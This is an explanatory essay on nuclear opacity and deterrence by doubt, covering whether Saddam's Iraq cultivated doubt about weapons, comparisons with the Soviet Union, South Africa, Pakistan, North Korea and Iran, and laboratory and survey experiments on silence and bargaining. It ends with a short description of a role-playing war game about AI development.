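Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, writes that scholars have found no evidence in the captured records of a strategy of deterrence by doubt. For a decade, Iraq had publicly denied having the weapons, and there is no solid evidence that it claimed otherwise before 2003. The general who coined the phrase withdrew it, saying that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD", whether by a statement or by hints.

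The recordings show that Saddam knew he had disarmed. In August 1991 he complained to advisers that he had given the Americans "everything", including missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, without getting even a piece of bread in return. In 1998, shortly before the final break with the inspectors, he told senior officials he feared they might think Iraq was still hiding weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said.

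These statements show that Saddam did not deceive his whole inner circle, but they are weaker evidence about whether he wanted Iran to think he had weapons. A leader can tell his ministers that he has no weapons and still hope his enemies believe he does. Discussions about what to disclose are better evidence, because anyone who wanted to preserve doubt would have had a reason to object.

Pauly quotes such a discussion from May 1995, when Saddam's advisers debated whether to admit to the biological programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, argued that an admission would help France and Russia make the case for easing sanctions. Kamel feared that one admission would lead to demands for more, first about missiles and then about the nuclear programme. He advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents in warheads. In the passages Pauly quotes, the advisers worry about the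 United States, France and Russia, and nobody mentions what Iran might think.

Iraq had one documented reason to hide something from Iran. Husam Amin, who ran the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors, said officials withheld the Air Force document because Iran might use it to seek compensation for the victims of chemical attacks. That reason concerned Iraq's attacks in the 1980s and didn't depend on whether Iran thought Iraq still had chemical weapons.

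Other orders were meant to reduce doubt. In 1996 Iraqi leaders required weapons scientists to sign agreements to hand over any documents they kept at home, or face possible execution. The minister in charge of military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, imposed a similar requirement in 1997, and his staff handed over rooms full of papers. But after the Air Force document came to light in 1998, Saddam set up a committee to purge old records from weapons factories. He wanted foreigners to believe that Iraq had no weapons, but he also wanted to hide much of the evidence that would have helped to prove it.

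### Coups, subordinates and sanctions

Saddam may have obstructed the inspectors for reasons other than frightening Iran. As Helfont recounts, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz (2016) traced the obstruction to the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected Saddam from coups. After the Gulf War, Saddam had it hide weapons and documents because he trusted it most. When UNSCOM later insisted on learning how Iraq had deceived it, the inspectors had to investigate the people who guarded Saddam.

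Saddam had good reason to fear this. The United States had already backed an attempted coup, and its intelligence agencies had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam's son Qusay told security officers to hide war plans, staff lists, financial records and anything about the family when inspectors came. Officers were also allowed to use any means necessary to keep a team out until they had cleared a site. To the inspectors waiting outside, these delays looked the same as delays to move weapons.

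Koblentz's account best explains the late 1990s, when inspectors were pursuing the security services. It does less to explain the false declarations of 1991, when Iraq still had weapons to hide. Braut-Hegghammer covers the whole period from 1991 to 2003 with her "cheater's dilemma", in which neither denial nor disclosure could end the sanctions. The clearest example is the handover at the chicken farm, when Iraq gave up more than ever before and the inspectors responded with more intrusive searches.

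In her account, Saddam's subordinates were reluctant to cooperate because they feared a disclosure might anger him even if he had authorised it. Seeing others punished gave them little reason to take the risk. A court jailed the brigadier who had failed to hide the Air Force document in time. Kamel came home in February 1996, supposedly with a promise of a pardon, and relatives killed him within days.

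Officials also deceived one another. According to Duelfer, the military industry ministry hid purchases of equipment with civilian and military uses from Iraq's own monitoring agency, because the agency was getting in its way. Huwaysh said that some of his scientists carried on banned research without permission, though he had an obvious interest in blaming them. Foreign analysts who saw such contradictions could easily mistake this disorder for a deliberate plan.

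Pauly puts more of the blame on the United States. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it the punishment. But steps that make a threat more credible can make the promise to withhold punishment less credible, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. By the mid-1990s Saddam's circle doubted that compliance would ever end the sanctions. In November 1993 Iraq had accepted long-term monitoring, hoping for immediate sanctions relief, but got none. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made it American policy to replace Saddam's government.

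Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did, admitting inspectors would bring only humiliation and a greater risk of a coup. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, later agreed that his strategy depended on a credible prospect of lifting sanctions, which American leaders could not offer for political reasons.

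Pauly accepts much of Braut-Hegghammer's account but thinks it attributes too much to Iraqi mismanagement. He also acknowledges that the assurance dilemma cannot explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had even less reason to expect a reward. Detainees said that by late 2002 Saddam had persuaded himself that the Americans would not invade and that any attack would resemble the 1998 bombing, which casts doubt on the simple explanation that he feared an invasion.

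### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence that Saddam deliberately kept Iran unsure about his weapons would be a recording or order in which he told officials to do so, or rejected a disclosure because it would show Tehran that he was unarmed. Intelligence files could also provide evidence, because Iraq's foreign intelligence service had 150 officers working on Iran. If Saddam was bluffing, he would presumably have wanted them to find out whether the Iranians believed him.

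No document showing that Saddam planned to bluff about his weapons has come to light, and this absence is stronger evidence against a bluff than it would be in most governments. In January 1991 he recorded himself discussing fitting germ warheads to missiles and naming Riyadh, Jeddah and Tel Aviv as targets, so he had little reason to keep a bluff off the record. But the records are incomplete, and he often ruled through spoken hints. Duelfer also found no written plan to rebuild the weapons after sanctions, yet several of Saddam's lieutenants were convinced that he intended to do so.

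Iraq's motive for the supposed bluff was also weak. Duelfer himself reports that no Iraqi decision-maker described Iran as an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003. Iraqi leaders thought that they would detect an Iranian mobilisation in advance and that Iran's forces had problems with readiness and morale. Iraq did fear Iran, since most of its ground troops still faced the Iranian border, but mainly as a long-term threat.

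Doubt about its weapons was extremely expensive for Iraq. By Pauly's figures, the country's gross domestic product fell from $180 billion in 1990, the year sanctions began, to $20 billion in 1998. The war explains part of the fall, but sanctions prevented a recovery. Continued suspicion became less expensive only around 1999, when oil revenue was rising and other countries were losing interest in enforcing the sanctions.

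Saddam may have benefited from doubt that he had not planned. Duelfer reports that, in Saddam's view, the UN's inconclusive findings "gave pause to Iran". If Saddam noticed this in the late 1990s, he may have been less eager to settle the remaining questions. That is a much weaker claim than that he created the doubt to deter Iran. His reluctance would count as strategic opacity only if he passed up a chance to clear his name because he valued the doubt.

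Saddam's conduct gives little sign that he wanted lasting doubt about his weapons. Iraq handed over its documents in 1995, after Kamel's defection, and became much more cooperative in early 2003, although by then it had little left to show. Battle notes that Saddam also told the FBI that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake, whereas a leader who wanted lasting doubt would have had reason to consider it a success. He may have changed his mind about a bluff after it led to his overthrow. On the evidence now available, Saddam more likely failed to remove the doubt than cultivated it.

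### How innocence came to look like a strategy

People outside the White House also suspected Iraq. In a 2004 article posted by Brookings (2016), the analyst Kenneth Pollack recalls a Washington meeting in late spring 2002 that included nearly twenty former UNSCOM inspectors. A senior participant asked whether anyone doubted that Iraq was operating a secret centrifuge plant, and nobody did.

How much obstruction should have raised analysts' suspicions depended on how they expected a disarmed state to behave. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that a state has hidden weapons, and that a state with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If a disarmed state would obstruct them only 10% of the time, seeing obstruction should raise the analyst's estimate to about 95%. But if a disarmed state would obstruct them 80% of the time, to protect its ruler or cover up old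 lies, the estimate should rise only to about 72%.

American analysts also misread individual pieces of evidence in this way. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented intercepted messages to the United Nations in which senior Iraqis ordered officials to clean a site before inspectors arrived. He took them as evidence of a cover-up. Helfont uses the Iraqi records to explain that the officials feared inspectors would find residue from a long-defunct programme and think it was still running.

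Iraq could not easily prove that it had no weapons. It had destroyed much of the proof in 1991, its new disclosures only deepened suspicion, and the inspectors' remaining demands threatened Saddam's personal security. After the invasion, President Bush still wondered why Saddam would have accepted a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no weapons. This is puzzling only if one assumes that Saddam could have proved his innocence and chose not to, a choice that deterrence by doubt would explain. An observer who overlooks such obstacles can mistake a state's inability to prove its innocence for a strategy of keeping others in doubt. Helfont adds that the story of Saddam's bluff is convenient for the intelligence agencies, because it implies that a clever dictator fooled them.

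### How much Iraq's conduct mattered in Washington

Even a perfect declaration might not have saved Saddam. In February 2002 Bush suggested that Saddam might change if he thought the Americans would overthrow him, which implies that Saddam could still have avoided war. But in March Bush reportedly told a group of senators "we're taking him out", and in July Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told a State Department official that the president had made up his mind. Just before the invasion, Bush said privately that American troops would invade even if Saddam left the country. Pauly concludes that Saddam probably could not have prevented the war.

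Some Iraqi officials had reached the same conclusion. In February 2003, when Hans Blix pressed them to be more forthcoming, Husam Amin replied, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen."

Some of the evidence about Bush's intentions comes from later recollections, and a president who has made up his mind can still be open to changing it. Debs and Monteiro, in their rationalist account, give uncertainty about Iraqi weapons a much larger role in the decision. But if Bush mainly wanted to remove Saddam, doubt about the weapons mattered less to his choice than to his ability to win support for it. Powell could not have made the same case to the Security Council if everyone had known that Iraq had disarmed.

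## Comparing other states that kept others guessing

A superpower tolerated Israel's opacity, while Iraq had almost no foreign support, so neither case shows how keeping rivals unsure usually turns out. Five other governments have left foreigners guessing about their weapons.

| Case | What it had | What it signalled | Main audience | What it gained | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1957–61 | A handful of intercontinental missiles | Mass production | United States and its allies | Prestige, but not its demands over Berlin | Satellites exposed the claim |
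| South Africa, 1978–93 | Six bombs by 1989 | Denial, with a plan to hint later | Western governments | Little that anyone can show | It dismantled the bombs, then admitted to them |
| Pakistan, 1987–98 | Probably the parts for a bomb | An ability to build one | India and the United States | American aid until 1990 | Open tests |
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Plutonium for at least one or two bombs | Denials, then a "deterrent" | United States | Fuel and time | An open test |
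| Iran since June 2025 | Unknown | Silence about its uranium | United States and Israel | Possibly some protection for the uranium | War, with the doubt unresolved |

### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on a similar rocket that October. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then spent four years suggesting that his factories were mass-producing such missiles. In November 1959 he said that one plant had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he didn't give their range. The missile tested in 1957 took hours to prepare and needed such expensive launch pads that the Soviet Union built only a few. Khrushchev's son Sergei, a rocket engineer, later recalled asking his father how he could boast of making missiles like sausages when the country had two or three. Khrushchev replied that the important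 thing was for the Americans to believe it.

This was a bluff, but it depended on opacity because foreigners could not see most of Soviet territory. American U-2 spy planes found few missile sites between 1956 and 1960, but photographed only part of the country. In 1958 American analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first.

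Khrushchev got little for the bluff. In November 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, but they stayed. His claims may have helped him justify large cuts to the Soviet army in 1960, but they also helped John F. Kennedy, who campaigned that year on a supposed "missile gap". According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, Sputnik, the imaginary gap and Khrushchev's "intemperate pronouncements" sped up American weapons production. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Fear of a gap cannot explain the whole build-up, because President Eisenhower had started both programmes and Kennedy's government kept expanding them after satellites had shown that the United States was ahead.

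### South Africa's three stages

In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and under Western pressure South Africa abandoned its preparations there. The following year its government adopted a three-stage plan. First, it would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces seriously threatened the country, it would privately tell the United States or another major power what it had. If that failed to bring help, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one.

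The plan was unusual because it aimed to alarm friendly governments more than enemies. South Africa had no use for a nuclear strike on guerrillas, but a Western government that learned of the bombs might intervene to stop a crisis from becoming nuclear. South Africa had built six bombs by 1989, each small enough for an aircraft to carry. According to President F. W. de Klerk, the country never moved beyond the plan's first stage. But in 1987, during heavy fighting in Angola, officials put up a shed over one of the old test shafts and inspected the shaft. They may have wanted satellites to detect the activity, or they may have wanted to know whether the shaft still worked.

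There is little sign that doubt about its nuclear weapons protected South Africa. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, later said that Cuban troops in Angola advanced in groups of no more than 1,000 because South Africa might have such weapons. If so, the suspicion changed how the troops moved but did not keep them out of Angola. In December 1988, Cuba agreed to withdraw them as part of a settlement that also gave Namibia its independence. South Africa had not revealed anything about its nuclear program to get that settlement.

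De Klerk ended the programme once the threat had receded. South Africa dismantled its weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and admitted only in March 1993 that it had built the bombs. It had destroyed many design documents but kept the operating records of its enrichment plant, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could compare the uranium it had made with the uranium it handed over. In Iraq, secret destruction had made this check much harder. South Africa also wanted inspectors to succeed, and its new relations with the West gave it good reason to expect a reward.

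### Pakistan and the American certificate

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment plant. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, aid could continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. As in the argument between Warnke and Rabin over Israel's pledge, much depended on what counted as possessing a device, because Pakistan could prepare the parts of a bomb and leave them unassembled.

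Pakistani officials hinted at this ability while formally denying that they had a bomb. In January 1987, during a military crisis with India, A. Q. Khan, the head of the enrichment programme, told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had succeeded. That March, President Zia told *Time* magazine that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished. Khan's interview appeared in print only on 1 March, after the two armies had begun to pull back. People sometimes cite it as a nuclear threat that restrained India, but it could have affected the crisis only if someone passed the message on privately.

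American presidents signed the certificate every year until 1989. In October 1990 George H. W. Bush refused, and most aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by then, so Pakistan mattered less to Washington, but American officials had also seen signs that Pakistan had moved closer to a finished weapon. The timing suggests but does not prove that Washington had been willing to overlook Pakistan's weapons work.

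Pakistan became more candid once it had less aid to lose. In 1992 its foreign secretary said publicly that the country had the components for at least one bomb. It still did not test until May 1998, 17 days after India did. President Clinton offered aircraft and aid if Pakistan held back, but after India's tests, holding back might have made Pakistan look unable to test, much as a silent state looks weak in the unraveling argument.

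### North Korea before its first test

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American intelligence came to think it might have enough for one or two weapons. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor in return for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two new reactors. The deal postponed the inspections that might have settled how much plutonium North Korea already had. Washington accepted this doubt to stop further production.

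The agreement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. A year later, its officials showed American visitors a jar of what looked like plutonium metal. One of the visitors, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded that North Korea could probably make plutonium, but he had seen no proof of a bomb. During the same visit, a vice minister worried aloud about what would happen if the Americans went home and reported that North Korea had a bomb.

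In February 2005 North Korea dropped this caution and announced that it had made nuclear weapons. Many outsiders remained unsure, because North Korea would have gained from the claim even if it were false. It tested a device on 9 October 2006. The explosion released less than a kiloton of energy, although North Korea had told China to expect about four. The test proved that North Korea had a nuclear device but suggested that the device worked badly. North Korea tested again in 2009.

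### Iran's missing uranium

Until June 2025 Iran was a case of latency more than opacity. It was close to being able to build a bomb but had not built one, and inspectors regularly measured its uranium. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines whether being this close protected Iran after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. For the first time, Iranian officials threatened to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation. Unlike deterrence by doubt, it relies on what a state might build after an attack.

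At first the threat seems to have made the United States more careful about responding to Iran's allies. But as the fighting in 2024 exposed the limits of Iran's conventional forces, its leaders probably came to see the programme as a target. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that they quietly advanced some weapons-related work while trying to reduce tensions. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined on 22 June. Three months earlier, American intelligence had assessed that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

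Since the attacks, inspectors cannot say how much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is left or where it is. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. In September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for reports on the uranium. On 2 February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored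 enriched uranium.

Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency says it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

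Some observers think the doubt is deliberate. After the strikes, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that nobody knew exactly what had happened at Fordow, an underground enrichment site. The IRAM Center's *Iran's Suspension of IAEA Cooperation is a Political Gamble* argues that Iranian officials believe openness would invite more strikes, while secrecy would preserve some deterrence. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing in the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, also thought Iran wanted to show enough latent capability to prevent further attacks without openly building a weapon.

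Iran gives a more defensive reason. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it said it had no solid guarantee that attackers would not use what inspectors learned. The United States sits on the IAEA's board and is offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. The transparency-security trade-off is acute here, because a report that located the uranium could also serve as a target list. Iran's reason resembles what Saddam told the FBI about inspectors and Iran, and Iran could have this concern without wanting anyone to think it has a bomb.

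Bomb damage cannot explain all of Iran's silence. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, including a research reactor in Tehran. Yet in the months before the agency's June 2026 report, its inspectors reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. A government at war may still have ordinary security reasons for keeping foreigners out of undamaged sites.

The doubt did not prevent another war. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva. The IAEA later saw damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant, although The Jerusalem Post reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. The attackers may have been unable to find or reach the uranium, or may have had other priorities. Secrecy could therefore still have protected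 the uranium.

The fighting had not resolved the question by June. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* describes efforts to reach a preliminary deal that would leave nuclear issues for later. Talks were deadlocked in November. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

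If inspectors return, Iran may have to account for what they cannot find, as Iraq did. If they found only 400 kilograms, the missing 41 would be about enough for one bomb.

### When states reveal a secret advantage

A nuclear bomb still works after an enemy learns of it, so these governments hid their programmes or kept them ambiguous mainly for political reasons, such as avoiding sanctions or attack. Some conventional military advantages, however, work only while they stay secret. Green and Long argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can still benefit from revealing such an advantage if it is replaceable or hard to counter. Earlier scholars had mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal these advantages.

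Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that the United States tracked these submarines very successfully in the 1960s but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets adapted, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their lost ability to track the submarines. By the 1980s the United States was openly threatening them. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a strategy that explicitly targeted the submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis. A navy that makes such a threat reveals that it expects to find the submarines, but does not reveal its methods.

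Two episodes from the early 1980s show why a state might hide one capability and reveal another. According to East German intelligence sources, an American programme called CANOPY WING could disrupt Soviet military command, including nuclear control. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so the United States had strong reason to hide the programme. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and Green and Long think the Americans may have expected the slow-moving Soviet air defence forces to resist an expensive change of procedures.

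A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were real but apparently fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA found that the Soviets could better anticipate the threat, but it saw no evidence that they had a system to counter it. Mahnken counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 among the successes of selective disclosure.

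Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that extreme secrecy can weaken a weapon even in war, because crews never practise with it under realistic conditions. He also points out that appearances can mislead specialists. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while better American ships kept their missiles out of sight. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that technology will spread.

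Green and Long's argument fits Iran's uranium better than it fits a finished bomb. The uranium's hiding place loses its value as soon as an enemy learns it, Iran could not easily replace the material, and the United States and Israel have shown that they will respond with force. Under their argument, all three are reasons to conceal the uranium. Khrushchev had the opposite problem, because he had no advantage to reveal.

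### Patrons, tests and build-ups

Silence is most useful to a state when a powerful friend also benefits from it. The United States had reasons not to press Israel or Pakistan too hard, and Pakistan lost its aid soon after Washington's need for it declined. Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that "Israel's opacity works because it has friends" and that Iran's does not. But a friendly superpower might protect a state whatever it said about its weapons. Pakistan shows the value of silence more clearly than Israel does, because American law made aid conditional on a formal finding that Pakistan had no bomb, and its silence made that finding easier to issue.

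Pakistan and North Korea both ended doubt about their nuclear weapons by testing them openly. By then, each had already lost much of the benefit of staying silent. Pakistan had gone without most American aid for over seven years, and North Korea no longer received American fuel oil. Pakistan's immediate reason for testing was to answer India, while North Korea's was that its statements had failed to convince people. South Africa had also lost Western goodwill, because of apartheid, but it gave up its weapons instead of testing one. Losing the benefits of silence may make a test more likely, but only if the government still wants others to fear its weapons.

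The evidence that exaggeration provokes a build-up comes mainly from the Soviet case. The danger was especially great there because the United States was rich enough to build more weapons than the Soviets pretended to have. India could respond to Pakistan's hints with its own programme, but it had begun that programme earlier and was also worried about China. Angola could not have built a bomb to match South Africa's. A weak state that exaggerates its strength therefore runs a risk with a superpower that it would not run with a weaker neighbour.

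### What the record leaves out

Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since the United States was a main audience in all of them. The cases are also not independent, because North Korea and Iran could both see what happened to Iraq, and Iran could see North Korea survive after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Historians also have a skewed sample. Suppose ten states hide weapons programmes, and rivals discover and punish four but never learn of the other six. Historians would count four failures out of four, although most of the states had succeeded. South Africa's bombs nearly stayed out of the record. It dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before admitting they had existed. If de Klerk had said nothing, historians might have had only a suspicious test site and an uncertain quantity of enriched uranium as evidence.

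As with Israel, the record cannot show whether doubt prevented attacks, such as a possible Indian attack on Pakistan in 1990. The sample can also make doubt look more effective than it was, because it omits bluffs that nobody noticed and secrets that nobody found.

As with Saddam, observers may conclude that Iran wanted to create doubt merely because its silence did so. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* acknowledges that it is hard to tell from public sources whether Iran's leaders saw their programme as an asset or a liability, and notes that there was no single Iranian view. Some of Green and Long's cases have a similar weakness, since they rest on allegations from intelligence sources and on guesses about officials' motives. South Africa's motives are clearer because its president explained the plan after giving up the weapons, though by then he had reason to describe them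 as purely defensive.

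## Experiments, war games and surveys on how people treat silence

Experimenters can test on a small scale how people respond to uncertainty by hiding a fact from some players, showing it to others and comparing what they do. Historians cannot make that comparison for the crises between India and Pakistan, because they cannot rerun them with India certain about what Pakistan had. But the hidden fact in an experiment is usually a number on a screen, and a player who misjudges it loses a few dollars at most.

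### Silence about a number

Jin and colleagues tested the unraveling argument with a game in which a sender privately learns a number and can reveal it or say nothing, but cannot lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver wants the guess to be accurate, while the sender wants it to be high.

Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would respond, and on average they were right, so silence was often a sensible choice. The mistake was mostly the receivers', many of whom guessed too high after a silence. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs, so they really thought the numbers were that high and were not just being generous.

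An example shows how such mistakes can stop unraveling. Suppose the number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, so the true average behind silence is 1.5. If receivers discovered this and lowered their guess to 1.5, senders with a 2 would start revealing it. Only senders with a 1 would then stay silent, and receivers would have to lower their guess again. Receivers can learn to do this only if they find out what silent senders were hiding, which may be why repeated feedback made such a difference in the experiment.

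Governments seldom get that kind of feedback. The United States found out what Iraq had only by invading it. Governments may therefore learn less scepticism from experience than players who see the answer after every round.

The experiment suggests a simpler reason for silence than the one in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where an armed state fears what proof of its weapons would imply about its leader. Senders with low numbers benefited from silence because receivers were too trusting. A weak state could benefit in the same way, but only until its rivals learned from experience. In the model, the armed state would still have a reason to stay silent even if its rivals made no mistakes.

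Receivers in the laboratory were not suspicious enough of silence, although they had good reason to be, since they knew that every sender could prove the number at no cost. Foreign governments made the opposite mistake and were too suspicious of Iraq, which had destroyed much of its proof. Both groups may have thought too little about why the other side had shown them nothing.

### Bargaining with a hidden cost of war

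Quek's *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013) tested Fearon's two main explanations for war, which are private information and promises that a state cannot be trusted to keep. In February 2011, 70 Harvard students played the leaders of two countries bargaining over a prize of 10 points. Country A demanded a share, and country B could accept or fight. War in the first stage gave each side 5 points, minus 2 lost by fighting. If B accepted, the game moved to a second stage in which A was stronger, and war would give A 7 points and B 3, again minus 2 each.

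Some students knew both sides' costs of war, while others knew only their own and were told that the computer would give their opponent a cost between 0 and 4. Quek also varied whether A was bound by its first demand or could raise it after becoming stronger. Each student played five rounds under each of these rules, against changing, anonymous opponents. The table gives the share of games that ended in war.

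| | Both costs known | Opponent's cost hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A bound by its first demand | 17% | 23% |
| A free to raise its demand | 63% | 55% |

War was much more common when A could raise its demand. When Quek switched the rules after the fifth round, the share of games ending in war rose from 22% to 67% among students who lost binding agreements, and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained them. B had good reason to fight early, because when the game reached the second stage without a binding agreement, A went back on its first offer 93% of the time.

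Hiding the cost of war made no significant difference to how often games ended in war. Overall, 39% did when costs were hidden and 40% did when costs were known. Quek (2015) reports the same conclusion in *Rationalist Experiments on War*.

This is weak evidence that private information is harmless, partly because the sample was small. When A was bound by its first demand, keeping costs private raised the war rate by 6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the margin of error between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 18, and a rise of 18 would double the number of wars.

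A bigger problem is the design, which included no opponents with a low cost of war. In Fearon's theory, those are the opponents with whom private information leads to war. Students in the hidden-cost group believed that their opponent's cost could be anywhere from 0 to 4, but Quek gave everyone a cost of 2 so that differences in cost would not affect the results. If A is bound by its first demand and wants the highest average score, it should demand 6 or 7 points. An opponent with a cost of 0 would expect 5 points from war, so it would reject either demand. But an opponent with a cost of 2 would expect only 3 points from war, and both demands leave it at least that much. The theory therefore predicts no wars among these students even when costs were hidden, so the wars that occurred must have had other causes, such as excessive demands, anger or mistakes.

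Quek limits the finding to uncertainty about modest costs of war when power is about to shift, and notes that bargaining experiments in economics generally find more breakdowns when one side knows more than the other. The result about broken promises is much stronger than the one about uncertainty, and it fits Debs and Monteiro's view that fear of a later Iraqi programme might have been enough to cause war.

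In other experiments, Quek let players pay to send a threat. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay, but recipients did not reliably respond as the senders expected, and both sides often ended up worse off. If a state gives up silence for a costly signal, its rival may therefore misread that too.

### Vague threats and public support for silence

The survey in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) was about ambiguity of intent, not opacity, because the doubt was over whether an American president would use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan had argued in 2000 that even a vague nuclear threat can trap a president, who may feel forced to carry it out to keep credibility at home and abroad.

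The researchers gave 1,001 American adults a story in which a fictional president learned that North Korea was planning a chemical attack. Some participants read an announcement with no threat, some read a vague threat of a "devastating" response with "all military options" on the table, and some read an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons. In every version North Korea attacked Okinawa anyway, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president then retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

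When the president used conventional weapons, participants who had read the vague threat approved about as much as those who had read no threat, but those who had read the explicit threat approved significantly less. After a vague threat, participants also approved less of a nuclear response than of a conventional one. Neither threat made participants more likely to want a nuclear strike.

Participants might have missed the nuclear hint in the vague threat, so Smetana and colleagues asked another 151 people how likely various responses were. They rated a nuclear response only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, but the result suggests that people understood the hint and still did not treat it as a promise.

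The experiment measured how Americans judge their own president, not how an enemy decides whether to attack. Smetana and colleagues point out that if a president can back away from a vague threat without political damage, an enemy has less reason to believe it. Every president in the story also retaliated with at least conventional weapons, so the results do not show how the public would judge one who did nothing.

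Voters in a democracy could demand disclosure, but Israelis do not seem to want it. Cohen wrote in 2009, in INSS's *Nuclear Legislation for Israel*, that no other national security policy in the country has as much public support as opacity. His statement is more credible because he is a critic of the policy. His article proposed a law to govern the Israel Atomic Energy Commission and bring the nuclear programme under democratic rules.

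But an Israeli who supports the country's "nuclear policy" might want to keep the weapons yet see no harm in confirming them, or might support silence mainly out of trust in the government. A useful poll would ask separately whether Israel should have nuclear weapons and whether it should admit to them. Even then, the answers would show only whether a government could keep the policy going at home, not whether it deters anyone abroad.

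### Secret projects in a game about AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise about competition to develop advanced AI. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, the teams make their choices before seeing the others', and they can keep their policies or research secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

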